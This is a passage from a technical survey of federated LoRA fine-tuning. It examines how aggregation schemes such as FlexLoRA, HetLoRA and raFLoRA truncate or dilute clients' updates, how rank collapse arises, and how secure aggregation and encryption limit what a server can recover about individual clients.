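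The server's split of the singular values between B and A affects the next round's training, even though the product BA stays the same. FlexLoRA puts them all in B. *FedMomentum*, which also rebuilds the adapter from the strongest directions, puts the square root of each singular value in both B and A. When it was tested with all the singular values in B instead, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 34.2% to 21.6%. The paper attributes the drop to uneven gradients, since the rows of A that belong to strong directions then receive much larger updates than the rest.

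### Measured retention

Poudel and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how much of the average the rank cut keeps. They trained BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text, with four clients that held chest X-ray collections from the United States, Vietnam and Spain. The clients had equal weight and trained at rank 8. Across the twelve adapted layers, the eight directions that the server kept held 94.6% of the average's "singular-value energy", with a range of 92.9% to 95.4%.

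Poudel and colleagues don't say which round their figure comes from or whether they squared the singular values, as the definition of energy used here requires. If they didn't square them, the share of squared energy was at least as high as the figure they report, because squaring gives strong directions more weight.

Four clients at rank 8 can produce up to 32 directions. If these were all equally strong, the top eight would hold only 25% of the energy, so the higher retention figure means the real average was much more concentrated. The clients may have learned similar things, or each client's change may have had only about two strong directions, and the retention figure is consistent with both.

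Bai and colleagues report a similar result in different units. In a simulation where most clients trained at rank 200, the strongest 30 directions approximated the query matrices with an error ratio of 0.16. This is a ratio of norms, so if the norm is the Frobenius norm, those directions lose 0.16², or 2.6%, of the energy and keep about 97%.

FLoRIST lets the rank vary between matrices. For each matrix, its server keeps the fewest directions whose combined energy reaches a threshold, 90% of the total by default. The developers also tuned the threshold between 80% and 99% for each setting. In TinyLlama's query matrices, most singular values became negligible after the first 6 to 10, although some clients had trained at rank 64. Middle layers needed more directions than early or late ones, and value matrices mostly needed fewer than query matrices.

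In another TinyLlama test, ten clients took part in each round, all at rank 16. The reported download sizes imply that at the 90% threshold, the shared adapter kept about two to four directions per matrix on average. (The paper's two measures of download size don't quite agree.) That is fewer directions than clients, so some clients may have had no direction of their own.

### Where does the signal end?

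FLoRIST presents this as an advantage, arguing that truncation keeps what clients share and removes client-specific noise. Accuracy on MMLU peaked at a threshold slightly above 90%. MMLU is a reasonable test of general ability, but scores would hardly change if the model lost something it had learned from only one client.

In a later paper, *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA*, two of the same researchers, Ramesh and Dass (2026), ask where the useful part of the spectrum ends and noise begins. In the four matrices they examined from a large vision model, it took between 7 and 18 directions to reach 90% of the energy. In one attention matrix, it took 7 directions to reach 90% and 17 to reach 99%, so a small change in the threshold more than doubled the rank.

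Ramesh and Dass replace the fixed threshold with ScreeNOT, a statistical method that models the matrix as a low-rank signal plus noise and estimates the cut-off that would recover the signal with the smallest squared error. In their plots, the cut-off falls where the singular values level off after a steep drop. For one matrix that needed 10 directions to reach 90%, ScreeNOT kept 15. They report that their method had the best average accuracy of those they compared.

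They interpret directions above the cut-off as agreement between clients, and those below it as specific to individual clients. The singular values can't establish this, because a direction with strength 1 in an average of ten equal clients could come from all ten at strength 1 or from a single client at strength 10. ScreeNOT would treat the two cases identically. It separates strong directions from weak ones, and strength is only a rough guide to how many clients learned something. Some of what this model treats as noise is also what an auditor would look for.

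### How 95% can leave out a whole client

A retention figure measures how much of the average's energy survives the cut, and a single client may contribute very little of that energy. Suppose Poudel and colleagues' four clients had shared no directions, and three of them had changes of equal norm that together fit into the eight available directions. If the fourth client's change had 41% of the others' norm, it would have held only 5.4% of the energy, so the server could have deleted it completely and still retained 94.6%.

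Weighting by dataset size makes it much easier for the rank cut to delete a small client's change, because a client's energy in the average is proportional to the square of its weight. The Vietnamese collection had 12,000 of about 308,000 training images, or 3.9%. If all four clients' changes had the same norm and no shared directions, that client would contribute only 0.4% of the average's energy. A server that kept 99% of the energy could therefore still delete everything that client had learned.

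When Poudel and colleagues weighted the adapters by collection size in their single merge, the mean AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.743. They attribute the drop to the dominance of CheXpert, the largest collection. CheXpert's adapter was also the weakest of the four, so giving it half the weight could have lowered the score even if truncation had no effect.

Retention can rise even as truncation drops the private parts of more clients. In the earlier example, each client's change had a shared part with energy 1 and a private part with energy 9. If each part is a single direction, no two parts overlap, and the average is truncated to rank 8, the shared direction takes one place and leaves seven for the clients' private directions.

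| Equal clients | Energy retained at rank 8 | Clients whose own part disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 3 |
| 100 | 92% | 93 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 993 |

Averaging over more clients weakens each client's own contribution more, so the server can delete nearly all of these contributions and lose little energy. In the last row, it deletes 99% of the clients' own contributions and loses 1% of the energy.

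A retention figure from a late round can also mislead, because it doesn't count what earlier rounds deleted. In *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied FlexLoRA with clients of different ranks, where only some clients train the higher-numbered directions. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that those directions' share of the energy can shrink geometrically from round to round. In their experiment, the shared update could have had 64 directions, but almost all its energy ended up in the first 8. Truncating that update to rank 8 would keep almost all its energy, mostly because the other directions had already faded.

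A merged model can score well on a client's data even if it has lost what that client's training changed. After the single merge with equal weights, Poudel and colleagues' model scored 0.824 on the Vietnamese test images, close to the 0.831 of the adapter trained on that collection alone. But an adapter trained only on one of the American collections scored 0.794 on the same images, so most of the performance could survive without the Vietnamese client's change. Bai and colleagues tested FlexLoRA mainly on clients and tasks that were absent from training. Those tests show how well the shared model generalises but give little evidence of what it kept from each participant.

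Truncation within a round deletes the weaker singular directions of the exact average but leaves the top r unchanged, which limits the harm to methods that read these directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues' decoder uses only the top four, so truncation to rank 8 would not change the directions it reads. Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm would have only eight directions to use, as with FedIT. Both conclusions follow from the algebra, not from a test on a federated adapter.

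### Keeping what falls below the cut-off

*FedMomentum* truncates the average in the same way but keeps some of what the truncation removes. The top r directions become the new adapter. The server adds just enough of the next strongest directions to the base weights for the two groups together to reach a threshold, such as 99% of the energy, and discards the rest.

In the example with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the adapter would be diag(0.6, 0) and the base would move by diag(0, 0.4). An analyst who read only the adapter would find client 1 but would have to subtract the old base from the new one to find client 2. Traces of small, weak or unusual clients are generally most likely to be in the movement of the base. This movement is easier to interpret than the remainder in FedEx-LoRA because it depends only on the clients' products, not on how they factored them. However, it still mixes clients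 together, and successive rounds add up in the base, as they do in FLoRA. A cutoff that keeps 99% of the energy could also drop a client that contributes only 0.4%.

The developers tested how much this extra part helps on LLaMA2-7B, with ten clients at rank 32. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 34.2% to 32.5%, each with an error margin of about 1.3 points. The average over eight commonsense tasks fell from 69.0% to 67.8%. These losses are small, which could mean that the deleted directions mattered mainly to a few clients or that they mattered little to any client.

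The number of directions that FedMomentum had to move into the base fell towards zero during training. The developers take this as a sign that clients' updates were becoming more alike. A simpler possible explanation is that every upload contains the shared adapter from the previous round. As that adapter grows and each round's changes shrink, the uploads look more alike even if the new changes have nothing in common. Subtracting the shared adapter, BₜAₜ, from each upload before comparing them would distinguish the two explanations.

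When FedEx-LoRA truncates to save bandwidth, it truncates its remainder instead of the average. With N clients, the remainder has rank at most (N − 1)r, so truncating it to rank r loses nothing with two clients but can lose part of it with more. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the truncated remainder is the best rank-r approximation of the full remainder, but adding it to the rank-r adapter doesn't necessarily give the best approximation of the average. The resulting update has rank up to 2r, and FlexLoRA's method at rank 2r would come at least as close to the exact average.

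How the clients factored their updates partly determines which client loses most when the remainder is truncated. But a client whose directions are cut from the remainder may still have contributed to B̄ and Ā. Its change could then leave a blurred trace in the adapter, as client 2's did under FedIT, whereas FlexLoRA would have left no trace.

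## HetLoRA and clients with different ranks

A client with a weak device may not be able to train at as high a rank as a client with a stronger one. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 centrally on maths problems, raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased accuracy on GSM8K from 70.3% to 74.1%, but also the size of the update from 13 MB to 416 MB. A server that sets one rank for all clients either excludes weak devices or leaves some of the capacity of strong ones unused.

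In *Heterogeneous LoRA for Federated Fine-tuning of On-Device Foundation Models*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed HetLoRA for models small enough to run on phones. It lets each client have its own rank. Their second reason for mixing ranks was that when all clients used the same rank, high ranks learned quickly but soon overfitted, while low ranks learned slowly and didn't overfit.

### One round of HetLoRA

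Component k of an adapter is column k of B together with row k of A. HetLoRA's server keeps a global adapter with as many components as the largest client adapter. It sends each client only as many components as that client can train, so a rank-4 client gets the first four. The server selects these components by position, not by strength as an SVD would.

During training, a client may also lower its own rank. HetLoRA adds a penalty on the size of the last few components,

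λ · ‖last columns of B‖ · ‖last rows of A‖

and if the product of these two norms is smaller after training than it was in the received adapter, the client deletes those components and keeps the lower rank in later rounds. A setting γ determines how many components are at risk. At γ = 0.99 it is about the last 1%, presumably a single component at the ranks of 5 to 50 that Cho and colleagues used. This mild pruning raised the score of their smaller model on summaries of Reddit posts from 92.2 to 94.2, but pruning at γ = 0.85 reduced it to 60.3. Whatever a client learned in a deleted component never leaves the device, so even a server that keeps every upload can't find it.

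To combine adapters of different sizes, the server fills the missing columns and rows with zeros. It then averages the B's and the A's separately, as in FedIT, but weights each client by the norm of its product BᵢAᵢ instead of its share of the data.

### A direction cut twice

Zero-padding doesn't change any client's own product, but it affects the average. Suppose client 1 has rank 2 and finishes the first round with B₁ and A₁ both equal to the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so its change is diag(1, 1). Client 2 has rank 1 and finishes with B₂ = (1, 0)ᵀ and A₂ = (1, 0), so its change is diag(1, 0). With equal weights, the exact average of the two changes is diag(1, ½).

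Padding turns both of client 2's factors into diag(1, 0). The average of the B's is then diag(1, ½), the average of the A's is also diag(1, ½), and their product is

diag(1, ½) · diag(1, ½) = diag(1, ¼)

The direction that both clients learned keeps its full strength. For the direction that only client 1 learned, averaging halves its part in B and its part in A, which leaves a quarter of its strength. More generally, if a share q of equally weighted clients hold the same version of a component and the rest have zeros, the exact average keeps q of its strength and padded averaging keeps q². With one high-rank client among ten, these are 10% and 1%.

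In FedIT, cross terms can make up for the squared weights, but padded zeros produce no cross terms. Shorter local training shrinks FedIT's gap but doesn't prevent the loss from padding, which reduces a component to q² of its previous strength even if no client trains.

HetLoRA's norm weights reduce the loss in this example. Client 1's change has norm 1.41 and client 2's has norm 1, so the weights are 0.59 and 0.41, and the result is diag(1, 0.34). Cho and colleagues chose these weights to reduce the influence of high-rank clients whose updates contain little information. After the first round, however, the norm of BᵢAᵢ includes the adapter the client received, and a low-rank client receives less of it, so the weight only partly measures what the client has just learned.

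Cho and colleagues defend averaging the factors, arguing that averaging the products loses information about relations between clients. By this they mean the cross terms, which later papers mostly call noise. In their Reddit test, averaging the products and truncating by SVD scored 63.3, far below HetLoRA's 94.2. Later comparisons of HetLoRA with FlexLoRA, which also averages the products and truncates by SVD, are mixed. Wu and colleagues found that the two methods tied at 84.0% on image classification and that FlexLoRA was ahead by 2.0 and 3.5 points on GSM8K with two Llama models. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* reports that HetLoRA scored 73.6 against FlexLoRA's 65.3 on language-understanding tasks, but 50.7 against 52.4 on financial ones. These results give little reason to think that cross terms generally help.

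### An early test of zero-padding

Byun and Lee (2024) measured how padding affects a high-rank client in *Towards Federated Low-Rank Adaptation of Language Models with Rank Heterogeneity*. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, across 15 clients to sort news articles by topic, and gave the high rank to a client with good data. In the first round, that client's model was 84.3% accurate before the server combined the adapters and 39.0% afterward. In the second round, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 42.9%.

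Some of this drop could come from averaging with clients that had worse data. Byun and Lee's alternative, replication, helps separate the two causes. The server fills a low-rank client's missing components with copies of the high-rank client's instead of zeros. The components that all clients have are still averaged in the same way, but the high-rank client's accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 82.1% in the first round. The padded zeros therefore seem to have caused most of the drop, and the extra components must have held much of what the high-rank client had learned. The low-rank clients' average accuracy after the first round was 24.0% with both methods, as expected if they receive only the components that replication does not change.

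In a larger test, Byun and Lee gave rank 20 to 10 of 100 clients and rank 5 to the rest. Replication nearly matched the accuracy of giving every client rank 20, while sending about a third as many parameters. With zero-padding, the model learned more slowly than when every client had the same rank, and weighting by norm helped only slightly. Byun and Lee tested only two ranks and assumed that some clients have clearly better data, so these results are a poor guide to federations where rank depends on hardware alone.

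In the two-client example, replication gives client 2 a copy of client 1's second component, so the average stays at diag(1, 1). An analyst could then find client 1's change at full strength but might wrongly conclude that both clients had learned it.

### Rank collapse

Exact product averaging prevents the second cut but not the first, which repeats every round. Suppose the same two clients use exact product averaging and learn nothing new after the first round. The server holds diag(1, ½). It sends both directions to client 1 but only the stronger one to client 2, whose adapter has rank 1. Client 1 returns diag(1, ½), client 2 returns diag(1, 0), and the new average is diag(1, ¼). The second direction's strength halves every round, although no client has trained against it. With padded factor averaging, it falls to a quarter of its previous value each round.

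| After round | Second singular value, exact averaging | Its share of energy | Second singular value, padded factors | Its share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 20% | 1/4 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5.9% | 1/16 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.5% | 1/64 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.1% | 1/1,024 | 0.0001% |

Wu and colleagues call this process rank collapse, and define it for FlexLoRA and similar schemes when clients have different ranks. Let r₁ be the lowest client rank. Rank collapse occurs when the share of the global update's energy outside its first r₁ singular directions becomes negligible over the rounds. The update's rank in the strict sense doesn't fall, because the weak singular values never quite reach zero.

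Their proof starts from a fact about a single round. If C of the M participating clients hold a component and the server divides by M, the component enters the global update at C/M of its average strength among the clients that hold it. This is exact. To follow the effect over many rounds, they assume that the singular directions and their order stay fixed and that local training only strengthens or weakens each direction. Every round then multiplies each direction's energy by some factor, which tends to be smaller when fewer clients can hold the direction. If the largest factor outside the first r₁ directions is always at most g times the smallest factor inside them, with g below 1, then after T rounds

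energy outside ÷ energy inside ≤ (the same ratio at the start) · gᵀ

In their main setup, 10 of 100 clients take part in each round, and ranks 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 are equally common. Four-fifths of the clients can hold directions 9 to 16. If training adds nothing to these directions, the formula multiplies their energy by 0.65 each round, which leaves 1.4% after ten rounds.

Real training doesn't satisfy these assumptions, because directions rotate, mix and change places. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric rate may not hold in that case. High-rank clients can also offset the dilution if they learn fast enough. If client 1 in the example restored its second direction to full strength every round, the average would stay at diag(1, ½).

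The measurements suggest that such compensation can be far too weak. By the end of the image-classification runs, only about 0.001% of the energy in FlexLoRA's update remained outside the first eight directions. ECLoRA, another scheme that uses SVD, had 99.9986% of its energy in the first eight after 100 rounds. Cutting FlexLoRA's final update from 64 directions to 8 left accuracy unchanged at 83.8%. The share outside the first eight was also smaller when clients' data differed more, which is when an analyst would most want to tell clients apart.

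The aggregation gap doesn't measure this loss. Wu and colleagues report a relative gap of only 0.00014% for FlexLoRA in this setting, so the server reproduced the exact average almost perfectly, but repeated exact averaging removed what high-rank clients had contributed. All these energy figures come from an image model, and nobody appears to have measured how far the collapse goes in a large language model.

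Schemes that merge each round's average into the base weights should avoid this fading. In FLoRA and Malekmohammadi and colleagues' SPRA-LoRA, a high-rank client's contribution is diluted once and then stays in the base weights, so low-rank clients don't have to hold it in their adapters.

### Why saved models matter

Because of rank collapse, the final model may show little of what a high-rank client's training changed in an early round. In the example, the model from round 1 contains client 1's second direction at half strength, but by round 5 only 1/32 remains. In a real model, many other directions would probably be stronger than it by then. Comparing the base weights with a model saved soon after the client took part is much more likely to reveal its change, and using the client's own upload is better still. This is an inference from the algebra, since the published experiments measure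 energy and accuracy, not what a reading method can detect.

A change between consecutive saved models can look like unlearning even when no client has unlearned anything. With exact averaging, the model moves by diag(0, −¼) between rounds 1 and 2 only because client 2 lacked the capacity to hold the second direction.

The same mistake can affect a single client's diff. In round 2, client 2 starts from diag(1, 0) and returns diag(1, 0), so its change is zero. If the server subtracts the global update, diag(1, ½), instead of the truncated version it sent, client 2 appears to have removed the second direction. The server must therefore record which components each client received. In HetLoRA it must also record what each client pruned, because deleting a component also makes the client falsely appear to have unlearned it.

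### Averaging only over clients that hold a component

Wu and colleagues' remedy, raFLoRA, averages each component over the clients that hold it instead of over all the clients that took part. For three clients with equal amounts of data and increasing ranks, each client's weight is ⅓ for the components that all three have, ½ for those that two have, and 1 for those that only the highest-rank client has. The server adds up the weighted products and computes the SVD as before. In the two-client example, the result is diag(1, 1), and it stays the same if no client learns anything new.

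Sometimes no participating client can hold a component. In the setup with 100 clients, this happens to components 49 to 64 in roughly one round in ten. Ordinary averaging would delete them completely in that round, so raFLoRA keeps the previous version. (Wu and colleagues gave the competing schemes the same protection, so their measured collapse doesn't come from such deletions.)

The server has to make the correction before the SVD, while each component can still be matched to the clients that hold it. The SVD mixes and reorders the components, so a position in its output no longer corresponds to a particular group of clients. Wu and colleagues also tried rescaling the singular values after the SVD, according to how many clients could hold each position. This raised accuracy on images from 84.2% to 86.7%, compared with 87.5% for raFLoRA.

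On language models, raFLoRA's advantage over FlexLoRA was only 0.3 to 1.5 points after 20 rounds. Applying raFLoRA's weighting to HetLoRA raised image accuracy by 0.4 points. The lost components may matter less for accuracy than one would expect from the energy figures, though they could still matter to an analyst.

raFLoRA deliberately departs from the exact average. A component that only one client holds enters the result at full strength, which makes that client's change much easier to read but exaggerates its share of the combined training. Wu and colleagues point out that any noise in the component also enters at full strength.

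*RB-LoRA* (Ha, Oh and Jeon, 2026) calculates the same weights differently. It multiplies a client's share of all the data by a rarity factor, which is the total data divided by the data of clients that have the component. The total cancels, leaving the client's share of the data among clients that have that component. Ha and colleagues tested the method with ten clients at ranks from 4 to 256 and 500 to 5,000 examples each. (They call the model LLaMA2 in the text but the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 in the tables.) After one round on the Dolly instructions, RB-LoRA scored 57% on a set of 1,444 MMLU questions, against 53% for HetLoRA with equal weights and 54% with norm weights. After three rounds it still scored 57%, while the HetLoRA versions had fallen to 51% and 52%. With 1,444 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gap after one round is modest.

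### Putting the important components first

A low-rank client doesn't benefit from correct weights if truncation gives it the wrong components. *PreLort* (Waseem, Tastan et al., 2026) measured the importance of each component in a rank-16 adapter by multiplying the norm of its column of B by the norm of its row of A. After ordinary training, all 16 were about equally important, so a rank-4 client that receives the first four would get only about a quarter of the total importance.

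PreLort changes local training so that the first components matter most. At each step, a client computes its loss with the full adapter and again with the adapter cut to each lower rank in the federation, then trains on the average of these losses. In a federation with ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16, a rank-16 client therefore trains an adapter that must work at all four sizes. Training this way took about 40% more time. The server then averages each group of components over the clients that have it.

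With TinyLlama trained on Dolly, PreLort scored 33.9% on MMLU and HetLoRA scored 29.9%. The new averaging alone gave 29.6%, and the new training alone gave 28.7%, so the gain needed both. Other gains were smaller, such as about one point over HetLoRA for Qwen2.5-0.5B. FLoRA did better than PreLort on a topic-classification task with TinyLlama. Waseem and colleagues split the data evenly at random, so these tests don't show how the method handles clients with unusual data.

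PreLort also states that it avoids cross terms because the server averages clients' changes to A and B instead of the matrices themselves. But adding the average change to the common starting point gives the same matrix as averaging the clients' final matrices. PreLort therefore removes only the additional loss from padded zeros, and FedIT's second-order gap remains among the clients that hold a component.

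The nested training probably both helps and hinders an analyst. A high-rank client's most useful changes should survive truncation better, because they move into components that every client holds. But there they mix with every other client's changes, whereas in the later components they would have mixed with changes from fewer clients.

### Training some components and keeping the rest

*Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* proposes Fed-PLoRA, which avoids truncation when the server sends the adapter back. Every client receives all the components, picks at random as many as it can train, and adds the product of the others to its frozen base weights for that round. A rank-1 client therefore starts from the complete shared model while training a single component. The server averages each component over only the clients that trained it, so a component does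 not shrink if their training leaves it unchanged. Low-rank clients have to download more than they would with truncation.

Fed-PLoRA's developers compared it with other schemes on instruction following, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A third of the clients had rank 1, and the highest rank was 16. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with reference answers.

| Scheme | Similar data | Different tasks per client |
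|---|---|---|
| Fed-PLoRA | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| HetLoRA | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| FlexLoRA | 59.1 | 53.5 |
| FLoRA | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| FedIT, rank 16 for everyone | 66.9 | 61.3 |

FLoRA scored exactly the same as the untrained model. The developers attribute this to its restarts, but a problem with the setup could also explain it. Fed-PLoRA came within two points of the score achieved by giving every client rank 16. In a separate test on judging grammar, training randomly chosen components worked better than always training the first ones, and keeping the untrained components in the base worked better than dropping them.

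The developers also found that during training, each component became more similar across clients, while different components stayed dissimilar. This should make it easier for a server to compare uploads component by component. An upload omits the components that the client kept frozen, so it is only part of an adapter. To measure the client's change, the server has to subtract the earlier versions of only the trained components.

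## When the server sees only sums

Whatever scheme a federation uses, a server that keeps each client's upload can measure that client's change before averaging. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents this by giving the server only the total of the clients' uploads. It also limits which schemes the server can run.

### How the masks cancel

*DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each client rounds its numbers to integers in a fixed range, and sums that exceed the range wrap around, like hours on a clock. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret seed and expands it into a mask, a list of random numbers as long as the upload. One client adds the mask to its upload and the other subtracts it.

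Suppose three clients hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 10, clients 1 and 3 share −7, and clients 2 and 3 share 2:

client 1 sends 3 + 10 − 7 = 6

client 2 sends 5 − 10 + 2 = −3

client 3 sends 4 + 7 − 2 = 9

The uploads add up to 12, the same as 3 + 5 + 4, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real masks are spread evenly over the whole range, so a single masked number could correspond to any original value.

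If client 3 loses its connection before uploading, the other two uploads add up to 3 instead of 8, because the masks they share with client 3 don't cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves this with secret sharing. Each client splits its secrets into pieces and gives them to the others, who can help the server rebuild the missing masks if more than half of the clients remain. But if client 3 were only late, the server could then unmask its upload when it arrived. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask. For any one client, the others will help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

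The protocol also works for weighted averages. Each client multiplies its upload by its number of examples before masking it, and the server divides the sum by the total number of examples.

Mehmood and colleagues replace the masks with a committee of a few clients. Clients split their updates into encrypted shares for the committee, which adds up the shares and returns only sums. This makes the protocol faster, but an analyst at the server still gets only one total per round.

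### Which schemes need only sums

FedIT's server needs only the weighted sum of the B's and the weighted sum of the A's, so it can work with masked uploads. FFA-LoRA's clients send only B, as *RBLA+* notes, so its server needs only one sum. RoLoRA, which trains A and B in alternate rounds, also needs only one sum per round. FedRot-LoRA's clients rotate their factors before uploading them, so masking doesn't interfere with the alignment.

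Masking leaves a gap when clients train at different ranks. In *Federated Sketching LoRA*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2025) let each client train a random selection of a shared adapter's components and show that masking still works. Two clients share masks only for the components that both train. If only one client trains a component, it uploads that component unmasked. A mask wouldn't help, because the sum would still be that client's contribution.

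HetLoRA would have the same problem with its highest-numbered components. In the setup that Wu and colleagues used to study rank collapse, 20 of 100 clients had rank 64 and ten clients took part per round. In about 27% of rounds, exactly one participant would hold components 49 to 64, and the server could read that part of the client's adapter despite the masks.

As published, FLoRA, FedEx-LoRA and FlexLoRA don't work with masked factors. Fang and colleagues note that the servers in FlexLoRA and FLoRA use each client's own B and A, though their objections to both schemes concern computation and communication, not privacy. FedEx-LoRA's remainder requires the sum of the products BᵢAᵢ, which the server can't compute from the sums of the factors.

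| Scheme | What the server needs | Can it use masked factors? | Is the combined update exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | Sum of B's and sum of A's | Yes | No |
| FFA-LoRA | Sum of B's | Yes | Yes |
| RoLoRA | Sum of the matrix trained in that round | Yes | Yes |
| HetLoRA | Sums of padded B's and A's | Yes, but a component with one holder stays exposed | No |
| FLoRA | Every client's B and A | No | Yes |
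| FedEx-LoRA | Sums of B's, A's and products | No | Yes, unless the server truncates the remainder |
| FlexLoRA | Sum of products | No | Only before truncation |

Stacking keeps the raw data with the clients, but the server can read each client's adapter in the stack. *FedCoT* (2025), which adopts FLoRA's stacking to train models for reasoning, therefore overstates this privacy in describing stacking as noise-free aggregation that protects data privacy. Masking can't fix this, because even if each client filled only its own slot in an otherwise empty stack and masked the whole thing, the sum would still be the full stack, with every block intact. Shen and colleagues instead add privacy noise to the shared modules that they stack, which blurs each client's module without hiding it.

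Clients could also multiply out BᵢAᵢ and send the masked product. The server would then get the exact average of the products, which is enough for FlexLoRA's SVD and FLoRA's change to the base weights. It could also compute FedEx-LoRA's remainder if clients sent their masked factors too. But a 4,096 × 4,096 product has 256 times as many entries as a rank-8 adapter, and clients can't compress it after masking because the masks are random.

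The server could also recover the exact average from smaller uploads. If all clients use the same random matrices Ω and Ψ, client i can send masked copies of the thin products BᵢAᵢΩ and ΨBᵢAᵢ. These add up to MΩ and ΨM, where M is that average. The server can rebuild M if the number of columns in Ω and the number of rows in Ψ are both at least the rank of M. For ten clients at rank 16, each client would upload about ten times as much as for an ordinary adapter, or 8% of the full product. None of the three schemes does this as published, and rounding might cause problems in practice.

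As published, the schemes that combine freely trained adapters most accurately usually let the server see each client's adapter. FedIT can hide individual adapters from the server, but the aggregate it leaves to diff is inexact. FFA-LoRA and RoLoRA can hide them and still average exactly, but they restrict what clients can train in a round.

### What encrypted designs change

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *FedShield-LLM* (Mia and Amini, 2025) applies it to LoRA. Each client sets the smallest entries of its update to zero, encrypts the rest and uploads it. The server adds the encrypted updates, and only the aggregate is meant to be decrypted. Mia and Amini tested the design on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using three clients with similar data. Encryption took about 15 seconds per client.

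It is unclear whether the resulting aggregate is the exact average. Their algorithm encrypts the product of the two factors, which would make the average exact apart from the deleted entries. But they give an update size of about 30 million parameters, which is consistent with the size of the factors. The products for just two attention matrices per layer of the 7-billion-parameter model would have about a billion entries. If clients encrypt the factors instead, the aggregate differs from the exact average in the same way as FedIT's.

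A server that holds the decryption key could decrypt individual uploads as well as their sum. Mia and Amini assign the key to a trusted party in their security argument, but in their experiments the server used it to decrypt and evaluate the aggregate. They also argue that if the server colluded with all clients but one, the last client's sparse, low-rank update would still be hard to exploit. This would not stop the server from reading that client's weights, because it could subtract the other updates from the total and obtain the last update exactly as it was uploaded.

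*SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to combining accurate products with hidden clients. Clients send B unencrypted and encrypt only the columns of A that they consider most sensitive. The server can multiply each client's B by its partly encrypted A and average the products, much as in FlexLoRA. However, clients encrypted only 0.125% to 0.5% of the columns for a 3-billion-parameter model. The server still has all of B and nearly all of A, so it could probably read a client's output directions almost as well as without encryption.

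SHE-LoRA uses encryption for a different purpose, to stop attackers from reconstructing training text. Liu and colleagues tested it against DAGER, an attack that recovers text from gradients. On one sentiment dataset, with eight texts per batch, the attack's word-overlap score fell from 81 to 0 when clients encrypted a single column. With four texts per batch, it fell only from 90 to 66. A design can thus make a client's text harder to recover while mostly revealing what the client's training changed in the weights.

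### What several rounds add

One sum doesn't determine the individual client changes that went into it, but a server usually sees many sums over different groups of clients. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), each new global model is the old one plus a weighted sum of that round's client changes, so the server can get that sum by subtracting the old model from the new one.

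Suppose clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, clients 2 and 3 in another, and clients 1 and 3 in a third. If each client makes the same change every time, and S₁₂ is the sum from the round with clients 1 and 2, then

u₁ = (S₁₂ + S₁₃ − S₂₃) / 2

The changes of clients 2 and 3 cancel, leaving client 1's change u₁. The same method works for larger federations if there are enough different groups. It needs at least as many rounds as clients, and it can't separate two clients that always take part together.

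Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, showed that a server can recover individual users' updates from the sums even if it doesn't know who took part in which round. They assumed that the server knows only how many times each user took part in each block of, say, ten rounds, as device analytics might show. Their method searches for a participation record for each user that fits both these counts and the observed sums, then solves for the updates.

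The method perfectly reconstructed which of 1,024 users took part in each of 2,048 rounds when the updates were artificial and never changed. It was also perfect in most settings with a small image network, 100 users and 200 rounds. But the server kept the global model fixed in those tests, so each user started from the same weights every round and sent similar updates each time.

When the model changed normally between rounds, longer local training made recovery worse. For users with 64 images and batches of eight, the method recovered all of the participation record after one or two local epochs, 30% after four and none after eight. At a learning rate ten times higher, it usually failed even with short training. It also failed whenever there were fewer rounds than users. When it succeeds with changing updates, it recovers each user's average update, not the one from a particular round.

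### Why this is harder with LoRA

Some LoRA experiments have too few rounds for a server to work out each client's change from the sums. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues had 100 clients and 20 rounds, so a server would have 20 sums from which to find 100 changes. A small group of companies that trains together for many rounds would be much more exposed.

Client changes also vary as training continues. If client 2 makes a different change in its second round, the formula doesn't cancel the difference, and half of it ends up in the estimate of u₁. Changes that only shrink add little error. If three clients have orthogonal changes that all shrink by 20% per round, the estimate still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with client 1's true change. But if every client makes a completely new change of the same size each round, only a third of the estimate's energy comes from client 1.

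Larger groups make even small variations a problem. Suppose 100 clients take part in one round, and all but one of them take part in a second. The server can estimate the missing client's change by subtracting the second sum from the first. But if each of the other 99 changes varies by a tenth of its norm in each round, in unrelated directions, the leftover variation has 1.4 times the norm of the missing client's change. Comparing more rounds would reduce this error, but the starting model would also keep changing.

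FedIT adds a difficulty that depends on which weights the observer has. A server that runs FedIT publishes new averaged factors after every round. If δBᵢ and δAᵢ are client i's movements in B and A, then

change in B̄ = Σ pᵢδBᵢ

change in Ā = Σ pᵢδAᵢ

Both are ordinary sums over clients, so the server can try to separate the B's and the A's across rounds. If it succeeds, it can combine a client's two movements with the factors that client received and compute its full change. The merged product behaves differently:

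change in B̄Ā = (Σ pᵢδBᵢ)Ā + B̄(Σ pᵢδAᵢ) + (Σ pᵢδBᵢ)(Σ pᵢδAᵢ)

The last term contains cross terms, so this change is not a plain sum over clients. The first two terms depend on the current Ā and B̄, so the same client movement has a different effect on the merged weights in each round. Someone with only the merged models could factor each difference by SVD, but those factors generally wouldn't be the ones the server averaged because of the refactoring ambiguity.

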